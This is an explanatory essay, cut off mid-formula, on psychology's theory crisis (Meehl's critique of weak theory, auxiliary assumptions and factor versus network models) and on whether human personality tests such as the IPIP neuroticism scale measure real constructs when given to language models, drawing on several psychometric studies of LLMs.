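# Psychology's Theory Crisis and the Link Between Tests and Constructs in Language Models

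## From test answers to psychological constructs

Some psychologists say their field has a theory crisis because most of its theories are verbal statements too loose to predict exactly what an experiment or test should show. This diagnosis followed the replication crisis. From the early 2010s on, researchers repeated published psychology studies and often failed to find the original effects. Many psychologists blamed statistics and research habits, but some thought weak theory was the deeper problem.

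Loose theory also causes problems in measurement. Psychologists use tests to study attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as neuroticism, reasoning ability and appetite for risk, which they call constructs. A theory has to explain how the answers on a test relate to the construct, and psychologists have worked out that relation, to the extent that they have, for human respondents. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish personality profiles, risk attitudes and political leanings for them. A single questionnaire item can show how many steps lie between an answer and a construct, first for a person and then for a model.

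### A person answers

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use the item "I worry about things" from a neuroticism scale as their example. An item is one question or statement on a test. Neuroticism is a trait, a stable tendency that shows across many situations and differs between people. People high in neuroticism easily become anxious, angry or sad. The Big Five, the broad traits that personality questionnaires most often cover, are neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness.

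The respondent rates the item on a five-point scale. The item comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free public collection whose scoring rules assign 1 to "very inaccurate" and 5 to "very accurate". Under the standard IPIP instructions, respondents describe themselves as they are now, and in comparison with people they know of their own sex and roughly their own age. Someone who marks 4, "moderately accurate", has therefore compared herself with a group.

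Suppose a woman fills in the 120-item questionnaire that Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, assembled from the pool. It has four items for each of 30 narrow traits, called facets, and six facets for each of the Big Five. The items for the Anxiety facet are "Worry about things", "Fear for the worst", "Am afraid of many things" and "Get stressed out easily" (the pool omits the pronoun). She rates them 4, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to an Anxiety score of 13 on a range from 4 to 20.

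All four of these items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against it. Meyer and colleagues give "I keep my cool" as an example, and Johnson's questionnaire has "Remain calm under pressure" in the Vulnerability facet. These items are scored in reverse, so a rating of 2 earns 4 points and a rating of 5 earns 1. The neuroticism score is the average of the six facet scores. If it is high compared with other test-takers' scores, a psychologist may say that this woman is neurotic or, more carefully, that she is high in neuroticism.

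That is a lot to infer from four ticks on a form, but psychologists have several reasons for thinking it can be done. Most of these reasons rely on correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group of people. A correlation of 0 means there is no such relation, and +1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

As Johnson recounts, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built the questionnaire's 300-item parent by correlating people's answers to 1,252 items with their scores on the NEO PI-R, an established commercial inventory. An item became a candidate for the facet with which it correlated most highly. Goldberg then read through the candidates and replaced those that did not fit the theme of their set. Johnson later cut each facet from ten items to four, mostly by repeatedly dropping the item that fit least well with the rest.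 He kept "Worry about things", which had a correlation of .58 with its scale among 21,588 people who had taken the test online. So it counts as an anxiety item because people's answers to it correlated with their scores on an older anxiety scale, and because a psychologist read it and thought that this made sense. Johnson writes that without somebody's intuitive reading of the items, the psychological meaning of a set of answers that correlate remains "completely unknowable".

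Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One kind, test–retest reliability, concerns whether the same person gets a similar score on another occasion. Another is internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one scale agree with each other, and its usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs of items, after reversing the reverse-keyed ones, Meyer and colleagues give the formula as

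α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Alpha for Johnson's four Anxiety items was .78, which corresponds to an average correlation of about .47 between items. Alpha for the whole 24-item Neuroticism scale was .90, but because alpha grows with the number of items, 24 items need an average correlation of only about .27 to reach that value. A common rule of thumb treats .70 as the lowest acceptable alpha.

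A high alpha shows that answers go together, but not why. Worry, fear and stress may well go together in people because some underlying anxiety produces all of them. But all four Anxiety items are forward-keyed, so a habit of ticking "accurate" would also make the answers agree, and a respondent who agreed strongly with everything would score 20 out of 20. Johnson knew the advice to guard against this by including equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, but he chose not to require that balance, partly because he valued a high alpha more.

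A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among several scores. When many scores rise and fall together, a statistician can estimate how few latent factors would be enough to reproduce the pattern and how strongly each score depends on each factor, which is called the score's loading. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, did this for the 30 facet scores of 320,128 Americans. Five factors together accounted for 51% of the variation and roughly matched the Big Five. Anxiety loaded .83 on the neuroticism factor, but Self-Consciousness, which was also designed as a neuroticism facet, loaded only .22 there and −.64 on the extraversion factor.

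Even in people, then, the description "neurotic" is less informative than it seems, because equal totals can hide different answers. *A New Look at Neuroticism*, which used three large data sets and a different questionnaire, describes high scorers who endorsed everything, others who endorsed mainly the items about anxiety and tension, and others whose scores came mainly from worry and vulnerability. Those who endorsed everything were at greater risk of poor mental and physical health. Still, a psychologist who calls someone neurotic is relying on a pattern that has held for many people and has support from outside the questionnaire. Kajonius and Johnson cite research that attributes 83% of the reliable variation in personality traits over a lifetime to stable influences, such as genes and social maturation, and other research that ties traits to relationships, income and education.

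### A language model answers

A language model continues a text one token at a time. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, Anthropic's model. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. A model uses this same process when it writes about its worries. Current models compute the probabilities with a type of neural network called a transformer, and researchers disagree about whether its steps from test item to answer resemble a person's.

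The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to better predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which can include personality questionnaires and pages that discuss them. The pretrained model continues documents but is not especially good at answering questions. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and human feedback. People rank several of its outputs, and the training pushes the model towards outputs like the ones they ranked highly. This produces the helpful assistant that users meet, which is nearly always the model that fills in the questionnaire.

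A researcher gives the model a test item by writing a prompt, the input text. Chat systems usually also have a system prompt, which the University of Virginia's Research Computing unit describes as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour, such as tone or role, for the whole conversation. The prompt, system prompt and earlier turns must all fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account when it produces the next token. Temperature sets how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often.

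Somebody has to make each of these choices before the model can "answer". Meyer and colleagues gave questionnaires to 56 post-trained models, with each item in a fresh chat so that no earlier answer was in the context window. People filling in a form can see or at least remember their earlier answers, and in a separate condition the team left the preceding items in view. A system prompt told the model to act as a respondent and output only one of the valid answers. The temperature was zero.

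Researchers then have to turn the output into a rating. For the 46 models whose weights are openly available, the team used constrained generation, in which software blocks every token that could not be part of a valid answer, which here leaves the numbers 1 to 5. For the ten commercial models, they extracted the rating from the reply with a search pattern. With the open models, they also tried a method that needs no written answer, reading off the probability the model assigned to each possible rating as its next token.

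The methods can yield different numbers. Suppose a model assigns the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 10, 25, 45 and 15 per cent for "I worry about things". At temperature zero it outputs 4. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, it returns a 4 about 45 per cent of the time. The mean of the distribution is 3.55. All of these results describe the model correctly, and the researcher decides which one goes into the total.

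Temperature zero also changes the meaning of a repeated test. If the woman marks 4 in March and again in June, something about her has held steady for three months. The same model given the same prompt at temperature zero repeats the same computation, so it will return the same token, apart from small numerical variations. Researchers can usefully vary the wording instead. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, lists parallel-forms reliability among the checks that such research needs. Scores should stay consistent across differently worded prompts that mean the same thing.

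Some newer commercial models give researchers less control over this, so a procedure that was standard for one generation of models may not be available for the next. According to an error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains to developers that a reply from that model can begin with blocks of "thinking". A good deal of generated text may therefore come before the rating.

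### From the model's 4 to a claim about the model

The researcher then scores the model's answers exactly as they scored the woman's. They add four points to Anxiety for the 4, flip the reverse-keyed ratings, and average the facets into neuroticism. If they test a panel of models and count each one as a respondent, they can also compute alpha and factor loadings. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who or what produced the ratings, so the step from the model's "4" to a statement about the model needs a separate justification.

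Much of what supported the woman's 4 does not automatically apply to a language model. The item belongs to the Anxiety facet because of correlations found among people, and the instructions are written for someone who knows others of their own sex and age. Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a self that persists and a body for which threats have consequences, and that nobody has established these for current language models. It is also unclear what the statement would be about. It could describe, for example, the trained network, the assistant character that post-training gave it, or the network under one particular system prompt. Meyer and colleagues count each model in its default state as an individual, but say that what constitutes an individual here is an open question.

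The 4 could still be a sign that the model will express worry in ordinary conversations or give anxious advice, and a developer would want to know that whether or not anything in the model resembles human worry. But that is a claim about behaviour, and "the model is neurotic" can also mean something much stronger, which would need stronger evidence.

Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a test measures a psychological construct in a language model. Some accept human tests if the scores pass the standard checks, such as reliability and the expected correlations with other measures. Others want new tests designed for language models. The disagreement draws on an older one about validity, which is roughly whether a score means what its users take it to mean. On one account, an interpretation of scores is valid if the evidence supports it well. On another, a test is valid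 only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Psychologists who speak of a theory crisis would first examine the theories that were supposed to connect constructs to answers in people.

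## The view that psychology's deeper problem is weak theory

The diagnosis of weak theory is much older than the replication crisis. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist and philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, developed it from the 1960s to the 1990s, and later critics usually start from his work. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) described how researchers in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, personality and social psychology, tend to take up a theory with enthusiasm, collect inconsistent results, make excuses for the failures and finally lose interest. For example, when Meehl was a student, around 1940, psychologists published constantly on "level of aspiration", roughly what people demand or expect of themselves. By the 1970s textbooks hardly mentioned it, although nobody had refuted it.

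### Why the usual test is easy to pass

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but usually easier in psychology. A physical theory typically predicts a number, and as instruments improve, the range of results that agree with this number shrinks. A psychological theory typically predicts only a direction, such as that anxious people will do worse than calm people on some task. The researcher tests this by trying to reject the null hypothesis, which in its simplest form states that the two groups do not differ.

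But two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. With enough participants and good enough measures, a researcher will find some difference, and about half the time it will go in the predicted direction even if the theory has no merit. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference, dancing and interest in woodworking. Of all possible pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. Meehl later called this the "crud factor". He thought the relationships were real, not flukes, but that each had so many plausible explanations that finding a relationship did little to support any particular theory.

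He used weather forecasting as a comparison. Nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that predicted rain sometime in April. If it correctly predicted 1.7 inches on the 4th and 2.3 inches on the 9th, people would start to take it seriously.

### What a prediction depends on

Even a risky prediction does not test a theory on its own. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote out what a researcher has to assume in order to get from a theory to an observation:

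(T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and", so if everything on the left is true, O₂ should follow whenever a researcher observes O₁. Meehl illustrated the terms with an imaginary experiment on introverts, extraverts and stress.

T is the theory being tested, in this case that introverts and extraverts differ in how stress affects their need for other people. A questionnaire first measures how introverted each student is. To create stress, the experimenter then falsely tells some of the students that they got an F in an exam. All the students then take the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), in which they make up stories about pictures, and the experimenter scores the stories for a wish for company.

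A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary assumptions, claims outside the theory that the prediction also needs. Some concern the mind, such as the assumption that news of an F makes students anxious. Others concern the instruments, such as the assumption that TAT stories reveal a current wish for company. Meehl thought both were arguably as doubtful as the theory itself.

Cp is the "all else equal" clause, or *ceteris paribus*. It requires that no other influence works systematically against the predicted effect in some of the students, though they can differ in other ways. A top student might not believe the F, or might be furious with whoever marked the exam, and anger could change the stories. A weak student might not be upset by it because an F is nothing new.

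Cn covers the experimental conditions. It assumes that the experimenter did what the report describes, but an assistant who likes the theory might unintentionally cut some students' stories short.

O₁ and O₂ are the observations. If a student has a certain introversion score and heard the false grade (O₁), the stories should show a certain level of interest in company (O₂). If they don't, the researcher can infer that at least one item on the left is false, but not which one.

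Meehl also noticed that psychologists leave many premises unstated. Some steps from theory to prediction rest only on the everyday meaning of a trait's name. If a scale is called "anxiety", it seems obvious that high scorers will worry before an exam, so nobody writes that down as an assumption.

### How much a failed prediction should count

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much auxiliary assumptions protect a theory. Suppose the theory has a 0.5 probability of being true before the experiment. The prediction also needs four auxiliary assumptions, independent of the theory and of each other, and each has a 0.8 probability of being true. If the theory and all four assumptions are true, the prediction always succeeds. If any of these is false, it succeeds half the time, which is Meehl's figure for a directional prediction from a worthless theory.

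All four auxiliaries hold together with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the theory is true, the prediction can fail only when at least one auxiliary is false, and then it fails half the time, so the probability of failure is (1 − 0.41) × 0.5, or about 0.295. If the theory is false, the probability of failure is 0.5. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

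P(theory | failure) = (0.5 × 0.295) / (0.5 × 0.295 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The theory has failed its test but still has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. If the auxiliary assumptions had a 0.95 probability of holding, the same failure would lower that chance to about 0.16. Less certain auxiliary assumptions also make a successful test weaker evidence for the theory.

| Probability of each auxiliary | Theory after a failed prediction | Theory after a successful prediction |
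|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |

Repeating the experiment helps only if the auxiliaries change. If every new test uses different instruments and manipulations, so that its auxiliaries are independent of the earlier ones, six failures in a row bring the theory's probability below 0.05 at 0.8, and two are enough at 0.95. But if researchers reuse the same questionnaire and manipulation, the theory's probability stays at 0.37 however many times the prediction fails, because one faulty auxiliary could explain all of the failures.

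So it can be rational to blame the auxiliaries. A theory that starts at 0.95 would drop only to about 0.92 after a failure with auxiliaries at 0.8. In another 1990 article, Meehl discussed when this defence is legitimate. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a reader's summary with long quotations, covers that article in detail. Meehl followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. Meehl thought this was worthwhile only for a theory with a good track record of predicting things that would otherwise be very surprising. The changes should also lead to new predictions that prove correct. He complained that theories in soft psychology are protected this way without such a track record.

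The "all else equal" clause causes particular trouble because a critic can always suggest a factor that the experimenter didn't control. Rubin (2025) compares Lakatos with Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to expose theories to refutation. In Rubin's account, Popper's approach allows logical refutation but deals with noncausal theories, whereas Lakatos dealt with causal theories and accepted that logic alone can't refute them. Rubin criticises the compromise in which researchers accept the clause temporarily during a test, and thinks that adherence to Popper may be partly responsible for the sense of crisis after the failed replications.

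### Searching for effects and testing theories

Some psychologists have used this gap between theory and prediction to explain the replication crisis, in which many findings failed to replicate. They distinguish discovery-oriented research from theory-testing research.

In discovery-oriented research, a theory only suggests where to look for effects. One example is the idea that bodily movements and sensations activate abstract concepts, which then influence people's judgements. This idea does not specify which movement activates which concept. Researchers reported that people who turned rolls of kitchen paper clockwise scored higher on openness to experience than those who turned them counterclockwise, supposedly because clockwise movement makes people think of the future and hence of novelty. Others repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. This hardly counts against the general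 idea, since its defenders can say the kitchen rolls were a bad choice.

In theory-testing research, the theory implies the effect. For example, some theories of memory hold that people retrieve events partly by when they happened. These theories imply that people who have studied a list will confuse nearby items more often than items that were far apart. If people don't, the theories have a serious problem.

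Whether a theory strictly implies an effect or only makes it more likely matters for replication. Suppose again that a theory has a 0.5 chance of being true, and that researchers detect 80% of real effects and get false positives for 5% of nonexistent ones. A discovery-oriented theory might give each effect a 0.1 chance of being real if the theory is true and 0.02 if it is false. About six of every 100 effects tested will then be real. Researchers will detect about five of those and get about five false positives, so about half of their positive results will be false. If instead the theory strictly implies the effect, and the effect would have a 0.2 chance of being real if the theory were false, 96% of positive results will be correct. A negative result lowers the probability of the discovery-oriented theory only from 0.50 to 0.48, but it lowers the probability of the theory that implies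 the effect to 0.20.

### Theories left implicit in statistical models

In *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress* (2021), Eiko Fried, a clinical psychologist at Leiden University, argues that psychologists often mistake a statistical model for a theory. A factor model expresses what several scores have in common as one or more latent factors. When such a model fits the data, psychologists often conclude that the construct exists and causes the scores. On this common-cause theory, neuroticism makes people worry, get stressed and feel afraid, which is why their answers to questions about these feelings are correlated.

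Network theory has a different explanation, in which the things the items ask about cause each other. Rumination can cause insomnia, for example, and insomnia can cause fatigue, so no underlying disorder has to produce all three. The construct is then a name for the pattern that results from these interactions.

Fried tested whether good fit could distinguish the two theories. He simulated 10,000 participants from a system in which ten variables influenced each other directly, with no common cause, and then fitted a model with a single latent factor. The model scored .996 and .995 on two standard fit indices, where 1 is about the best possible score, and .012 on an error index, where 0 is ideal. When he instead generated data from a single factor and fitted a network, the fit was again excellent. For data collected at one point in time, each factor model has a network model that fits about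 equally well, so more participants or better data would not show which theory is right.

This affects the personality questionnaires too. Kajonius and Johnson's five factors describe which facets go together, but a good factor solution cannot show that five attributes inside people cause their answers.

Fried uses the term "latent theories" for causal beliefs that guide researchers but are never stated. Such a belief might lie behind the habit of dropping the items that correlate least with the rest of a scale, which is mostly how Johnson shortened his scales. On an anxiety scale, this makes sense if a single underlying anxiety causes all the answers, because a weakly correlated item is then a poor measure of it. But if anxiety is a system of symptoms, such as worry and fear, that cause each other, a weakly correlated item may still measure an important part of it.

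### What a formal theory adds

Fried defines a weak theory as a verbal, imprecise account that is vulnerable to hidden assumptions. It doesn't specify the size of an effect, the conditions under which it should occur or the shape of the relation between two variables. He and four colleagues showed that even "x relates to y" can take many mathematical forms, with very different predictions. A strong theory states its assumptions unambiguously, often in equations, so that anyone can work out what it predicts without asking its inventor. Fried thinks most psychological theories are weak, with exceptions in a few areas such as cognitive and mathematical psychology.

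Some theories of visual memory, for example, hold that people have a fixed number of memory units for features such as colour, that each unit is imprecise, and that the mind averages units that store the same colour. As with any average of independent measurements, the typical error then shrinks with the square root of the number of units. If four objects share the units equally, each gets a quarter of them, and the typical error should be twice as large as for one object. Researchers can test for this doubling, which is a much riskier prediction than that people remember less well when there is more to remember.

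Formal theories can also become too flexible. Some versions of this theory replace the square root with a free exponent that researchers estimate from the data. The fit improves, but the original assumptions no longer imply the curve. This change is visible in an equation but could easily go unnoticed in a verbal theory.

### The circle between measure and theory

Formalising the theory of anxiety would not by itself show that an anxiety scale measures anxiety. To check the scale, psychologists look at whether people who score high behave as anxious people should according to a theory of anxiety. To check the theory, they need to measure who is anxious, and they use the scale to do it. If the scale and the theory agree, both may be right, or they may share a mistake. If they disagree, psychologists have to decide which to change.

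In the 1950s, Meehl worked with Lee Cronbach on the idea that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations. In his 1978 paper, he described how researchers who drop an indicator that correlates poorly with the others also change the construct's meaning. He thought improving concepts in this way was part of the aim of science, but it might also lead researchers away from what they first set out to measure.

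Other sciences also need theories to build and interpret their instruments. Meehl's example was the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. The theory of how it works is highly corroborated and covers much the same subject as the theories that physicists test with it. In psychology, the theory behind an instrument usually has little to do with the theory being tested. If a researcher uses a questionnaire to select socially anxious participants for a study of how social fear affects vision, the theory about vision gives almost no support to the questionnaire.

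Psychologists often try to support theories with what Meehl called "stepwise low validation". One study shows that a test correlates .40 with the attribute it is supposed to measure. Another shows that a second test correlates .40 with a different attribute. A third shows that the two tests correlate .40 with each other, and the researchers take this as support for a theory that links the attributes. But with correlations of this size, only about a fifth of the reliable variation in each test reflects its attribute. The two tests may correlate because of something in the other four fifths, such as a shared format.

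Researchers can test a theory and its measures together. Meehl hypothesized that a single dominant gene underlies schizotypy, a personality makeup that can develop into schizophrenia. If a test sign appears in a proportion ps of schizotypes and pn of other people, and half of the patients' parents are schizotypes, the sign should appear in ½ps + ½pn of the parents. With invented values of 80% and 10%, that gives 45%. If researchers find close to 45%, and the matching figures for other relatives also come out right, they have some support for both the genetic theory and the test. Both could be wrong in ways that cancel out, but that would be a strange coincidence.

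### Other diagnoses

Many psychologists think that better methods should come first. Small samples, flexible analyses and journals' preference for positive results can produce false findings under any theory, and there is no point in explaining an effect that doesn't exist. The figures for discovery-oriented research partly support this view. If researchers lower the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, and enlarge their samples to keep detecting 80% of real effects, the share of positive results that are genuine rises from about half to 91%. When a theory strictly implies the effects being tested, that share rises only from 96% to a little over 99%. Better methods are therefore most useful where theory is weakest. They can establish whether turning kitchen rolls changes questionnaire answers, but a reliable effect would still need an explanation.

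Another view is that psychology has too few robust phenomena, meaning patterns that hold across samples, settings and methods. On this view, description should come before theory testing, because theorists with few firm facts to explain can propose almost anything. Fried also treats phenomena as what theories have to explain, and does not object to exploratory research that establishes them. But robust patterns are not always informative. Meehl's students gave him hundreds of them, including links between hobbies and religious preference. Describing a pattern in anxiety also requires a measure of anxiety, so the circle already exists at the descriptive stage. Still, a theorist with a few well-described phenomena has much more to work with than one who starts from the word "anxiety" alone.

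The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the paradox about precision but, in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), rejects the idea that psychologists should answer it with strong, physics-like models. He thinks too much goes on in a person's head for such models to fit. He wants researchers to build the best model they can, know that it is imperfect, and collect data until they can improve it. Meehl himself doubted in 1967 that psychologists could escape the paradox by building precise theories prematurely. One commenter on Gelman's post thought the paradox itself was overstated, because a directional prediction can be a serious test if the opposite direction is a real possibility.

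I think this dispute is smaller than it looks.

When researchers can't predict exact numbers, Meehl recommended that they predict a range, a rank order or the shape of a curve. A model that researchers keep revising can make such predictions.

### Giving the tests to language models

A researcher who gives a language model an anxiety scale and predicts from the score that the model will give overcautious advice relies on the same kind of schema. T might be the theory that anxiety makes an adviser cautious. The auxiliaries include the assumption, which psychologists rarely had to state, that the scale measures in the model what it measures in people. Evidence from human answers does not show how likely this assumption is to hold.

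To extend the earlier illustration, suppose this fifth auxiliary assumption has a probability of 0.5. A failed prediction then lowers the theory's probability only from 0.50 to about 0.44, and a successful one raises it to about 0.55. Testing fifty more models with the same scale would not fix this if the assumption is false for all of them, just as repeating an experiment with the same faulty questionnaire would not.

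The human theory of neuroticism could still be true, and a model's scores could still be useful. Meehl criticized tests of explanatory theories and exempted purely practical predictions, such as whether a sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide risk. A developer who uses scores only to predict which models give overcautious advice is exempt from this criticism too, although a correlation that merely differs from zero would not be impressive.

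Researchers who study models also avoid some of the difficulties that Meehl thought made human psychology so hard. He listed twenty, including formative events that nobody recorded and experiments that would be unethical. A researcher can give a model the same item in two fresh chats and reverse the order of the answer options in one of them. This takes little effort and directly checks the auxiliary assumption that the order doesn't affect the answer.

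## The view that human tests carry over if the scores pass standard checks

Some researchers try to check whether an anxiety scale measures the same thing in a language model as in people, using the statistics that psychologists use to validate a questionnaire on a new population. They accept the scale if its scores are consistent, agree with other tests of the same trait and relate to other attributes as they do in people. They don't think they first have to determine what goes on inside the model.

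### The case for studying behaviour alone

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose that researchers treat language models as participants in psychology experiments and study how their replies depend on prompts, instead of the network's inner workings. The replies matter most because they are all that users see. The method also works on very large models, whose behaviour nobody can yet predict from their internals, and on commercial models whose weights are secret.

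Hagendorff and colleagues think a word like "anxious" can help explain a model's behaviour even if nobody has found anything in the network that corresponds to it. They argue that the same is true of people. Someone can explain that a friend left a party early because she was anxious without knowing which neurons were involved. They call explanations in psychological terms "thick descriptions" and think these can make sense of a model's behaviour where an account of its internal representations falls short.

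In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert and colleagues apply a similar idea to questionnaires. They assume that models acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", from training text that contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and biases. These traits could affect what a model writes, so inventories designed for people might serve as diagnostic tools. The abstract of Max Pellert's Barcelona Supercomputing Center talk, also titled *AI Psychometrics*, refers to characteristics that models "exhibit (or mimic)". The research can go ahead without deciding whether models have these characteristics or only mimic them.

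### Eighteen models and 1,250 simulated respondents

The main statistical support for this view comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that led to a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team tested 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, none newer than 2024. Several were paired versions of the same model, one only pretrained and the other also post-trained to follow instructions.

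Their main questionnaire was the 300-item IPIP inventory that Johnson shortened. They added the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has a different origin, and eleven scales for emotions, aggression, values and creativity.

To compute a correlation, researchers need respondents who differ, and one model is not a population. The team therefore simulated 1,250 respondents by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a description, such as that of a bearded truck driver who lives on a farm. Each model rated 419 statements under all 1,250 prompts, one statement at a time.

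The team first checked reliability, requiring at least .70 on Cronbach's alpha and on two other indices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had an alpha of .97 on the 60 Neuroticism items. That corresponds to an average correlation of about .35 between items, compared with about .27 for people on Johnson's shorter scale.

Requiring several indices turned out to be sensible. PaLM 62B, a pretrained Google model, scored 1.00 on McDonald's omega, which estimates how far the items reflect a single factor, but its alphas ranged from −.55 to .67. This could happen if the model shifted all its ratings up or down together regardless of the item, because the reverse-keyed items would then cancel out the others.

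Convergent validity means that two tests of the same construct correlate strongly. The team correlated each IPIP scale with the BFI scale for the same trait and wanted at least .60. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate much less. The team compared each same-trait correlation with the correlations between different traits, such as IPIP Extraversion with BFI Agreeableness, and wanted the same-trait correlations to be higher by at least .40 on average.

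| Model | Alpha, across the five IPIP scales | Average same-trait correlation | Average gap to different-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B (post-trained) | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-4o (post-trained) | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (post-trained) | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (post-trained) | .76 to .85 | .59 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (post-trained) | .29 to .53 | .28 | .09 |
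| PaLM 62B (pretrained only) | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (pretrained only) | −.63 to .07 | .00 | −.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores passed the checks for reliability and convergence, but its scores for different traits correlated with each other at .55 on average, so the questionnaires did not separate the five traits well.

Criterion validity means that a score relates to other things as the theory of the construct says it should. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest Google model, these correlations were .74, .73 and .59. Neuroticism correlated with negative emotions in all the post-trained models, and openness correlated with creativity in the larger ones. Models that had only been pretrained mostly failed this check. The criteria were also measured with questionnaires.

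### Prompts that change the scores and the writing

The team then tried to set the scores on purpose. They used 104 adjectives to describe five traits at nine levels each, for example from "extremely introverted" through "a bit introverted" to "extremely extraverted". Combining these with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 descriptions.

The rank correlation between the prompted level and the score averaged at least .80 in eleven of the twelve models tested. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by only 0.78 points on average across the traits. Setting all five traits at once was harder, and GPT-4o's scores then moved by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 3.5 when the team targeted one trait at a time.

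Serapio-García and colleagues saw that checking questionnaires against each other might prove little, since they share a format and nobody had validated the comparison questionnaires for models. So they had four models write social media posts from the same 2,250 descriptions, then estimated the writer's personality with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's posts. Flan-PaLM 540B's posts often used words like "happy" and "relaxing" at the lowest level of neuroticism, and "hate" and "depressed" at the highest. Across the four models, questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the estimates from the posts, compared with the .38 that the team cites for people.

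### The same checks in 2026

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about a different kind of questionnaire in *AI Psychometrics*, which shares its main title with Pellert's study. The questionnaire's 13 items cover how useful and easy to use people find Amazon's product recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon. The team gave these items 500 times to each of four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3) and collected answers from 248 Amazon customers.

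They had the same trouble with variation, and changing the temperature or the random seed hardly helped. To solve this, they picked a first question at random and filled in a random answer themselves. The model then answered the other questions in random order, with all the earlier answers in its context.

For convergent validity, they checked how strongly each item loaded on its own construct, along with alpha and related indices. Every model passed except LLaMA-2, whose alpha for purchase intentions was only .41. For discriminant validity, they required each construct to share more variance with its own items than with the other constructs. They reported that all four models passed.

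Predictive validity normally means that test scores predict a later or separate outcome. Here it meant that the usefulness and ease-of-use scores predicted the purchase-intention score from the same run. They accounted for 44.3% of its variation in GPT-4o and 59.9% in people.

The last check compared the relations between constructs in the models with those in people. In people, ease of use had much more weight than usefulness in predicting purchase intentions, .65 against .22. In all four models usefulness had more weight, for example .46 against .30 in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues still count the models as consistent with people, because every weight was positive and statistically significant. Meehl thought this kind of directional test was too easy to pass, and here the models passed it even though the order of the two weights was reversed.

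### What the statistics leave open

These checks test some of the steps between an answer and a construct. They show whether ratings of related items agree, though a high alpha can also come from answering in one direction. They also show whether two questionnaires with different wording give similar results and whether a model's scores relate to each other as people's do. Users would have no reason to interpret the scores of a model that failed all of these checks, as Llama 2 70B did.

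Other steps depend on assumptions that psychologists could take for granted about people, such as that the respondent has something to report. GPT-4o's alpha for purchase intentions was .91, higher than the .83 for the human customers, although it could not buy anything in the study. Its answers could produce a high alpha just by being consistent with each other.

Differences between respondents also have different sources in people and in models. When psychologists validate a scale on people, they don't tell the respondents who to be. Each person brings her own level of neuroticism, and the correlations describe how these levels relate to other things about her. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the 1,250 respondents were one model given 1,250 prompts. Some of the biographies in the prompts directly described emotional states, such as "I'm a happy person" or a sentence about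 having depression and anxiety.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Leaving out wording and noise, write a model's neuroticism score under persona *p* as

score = *m* + *a*ₚ

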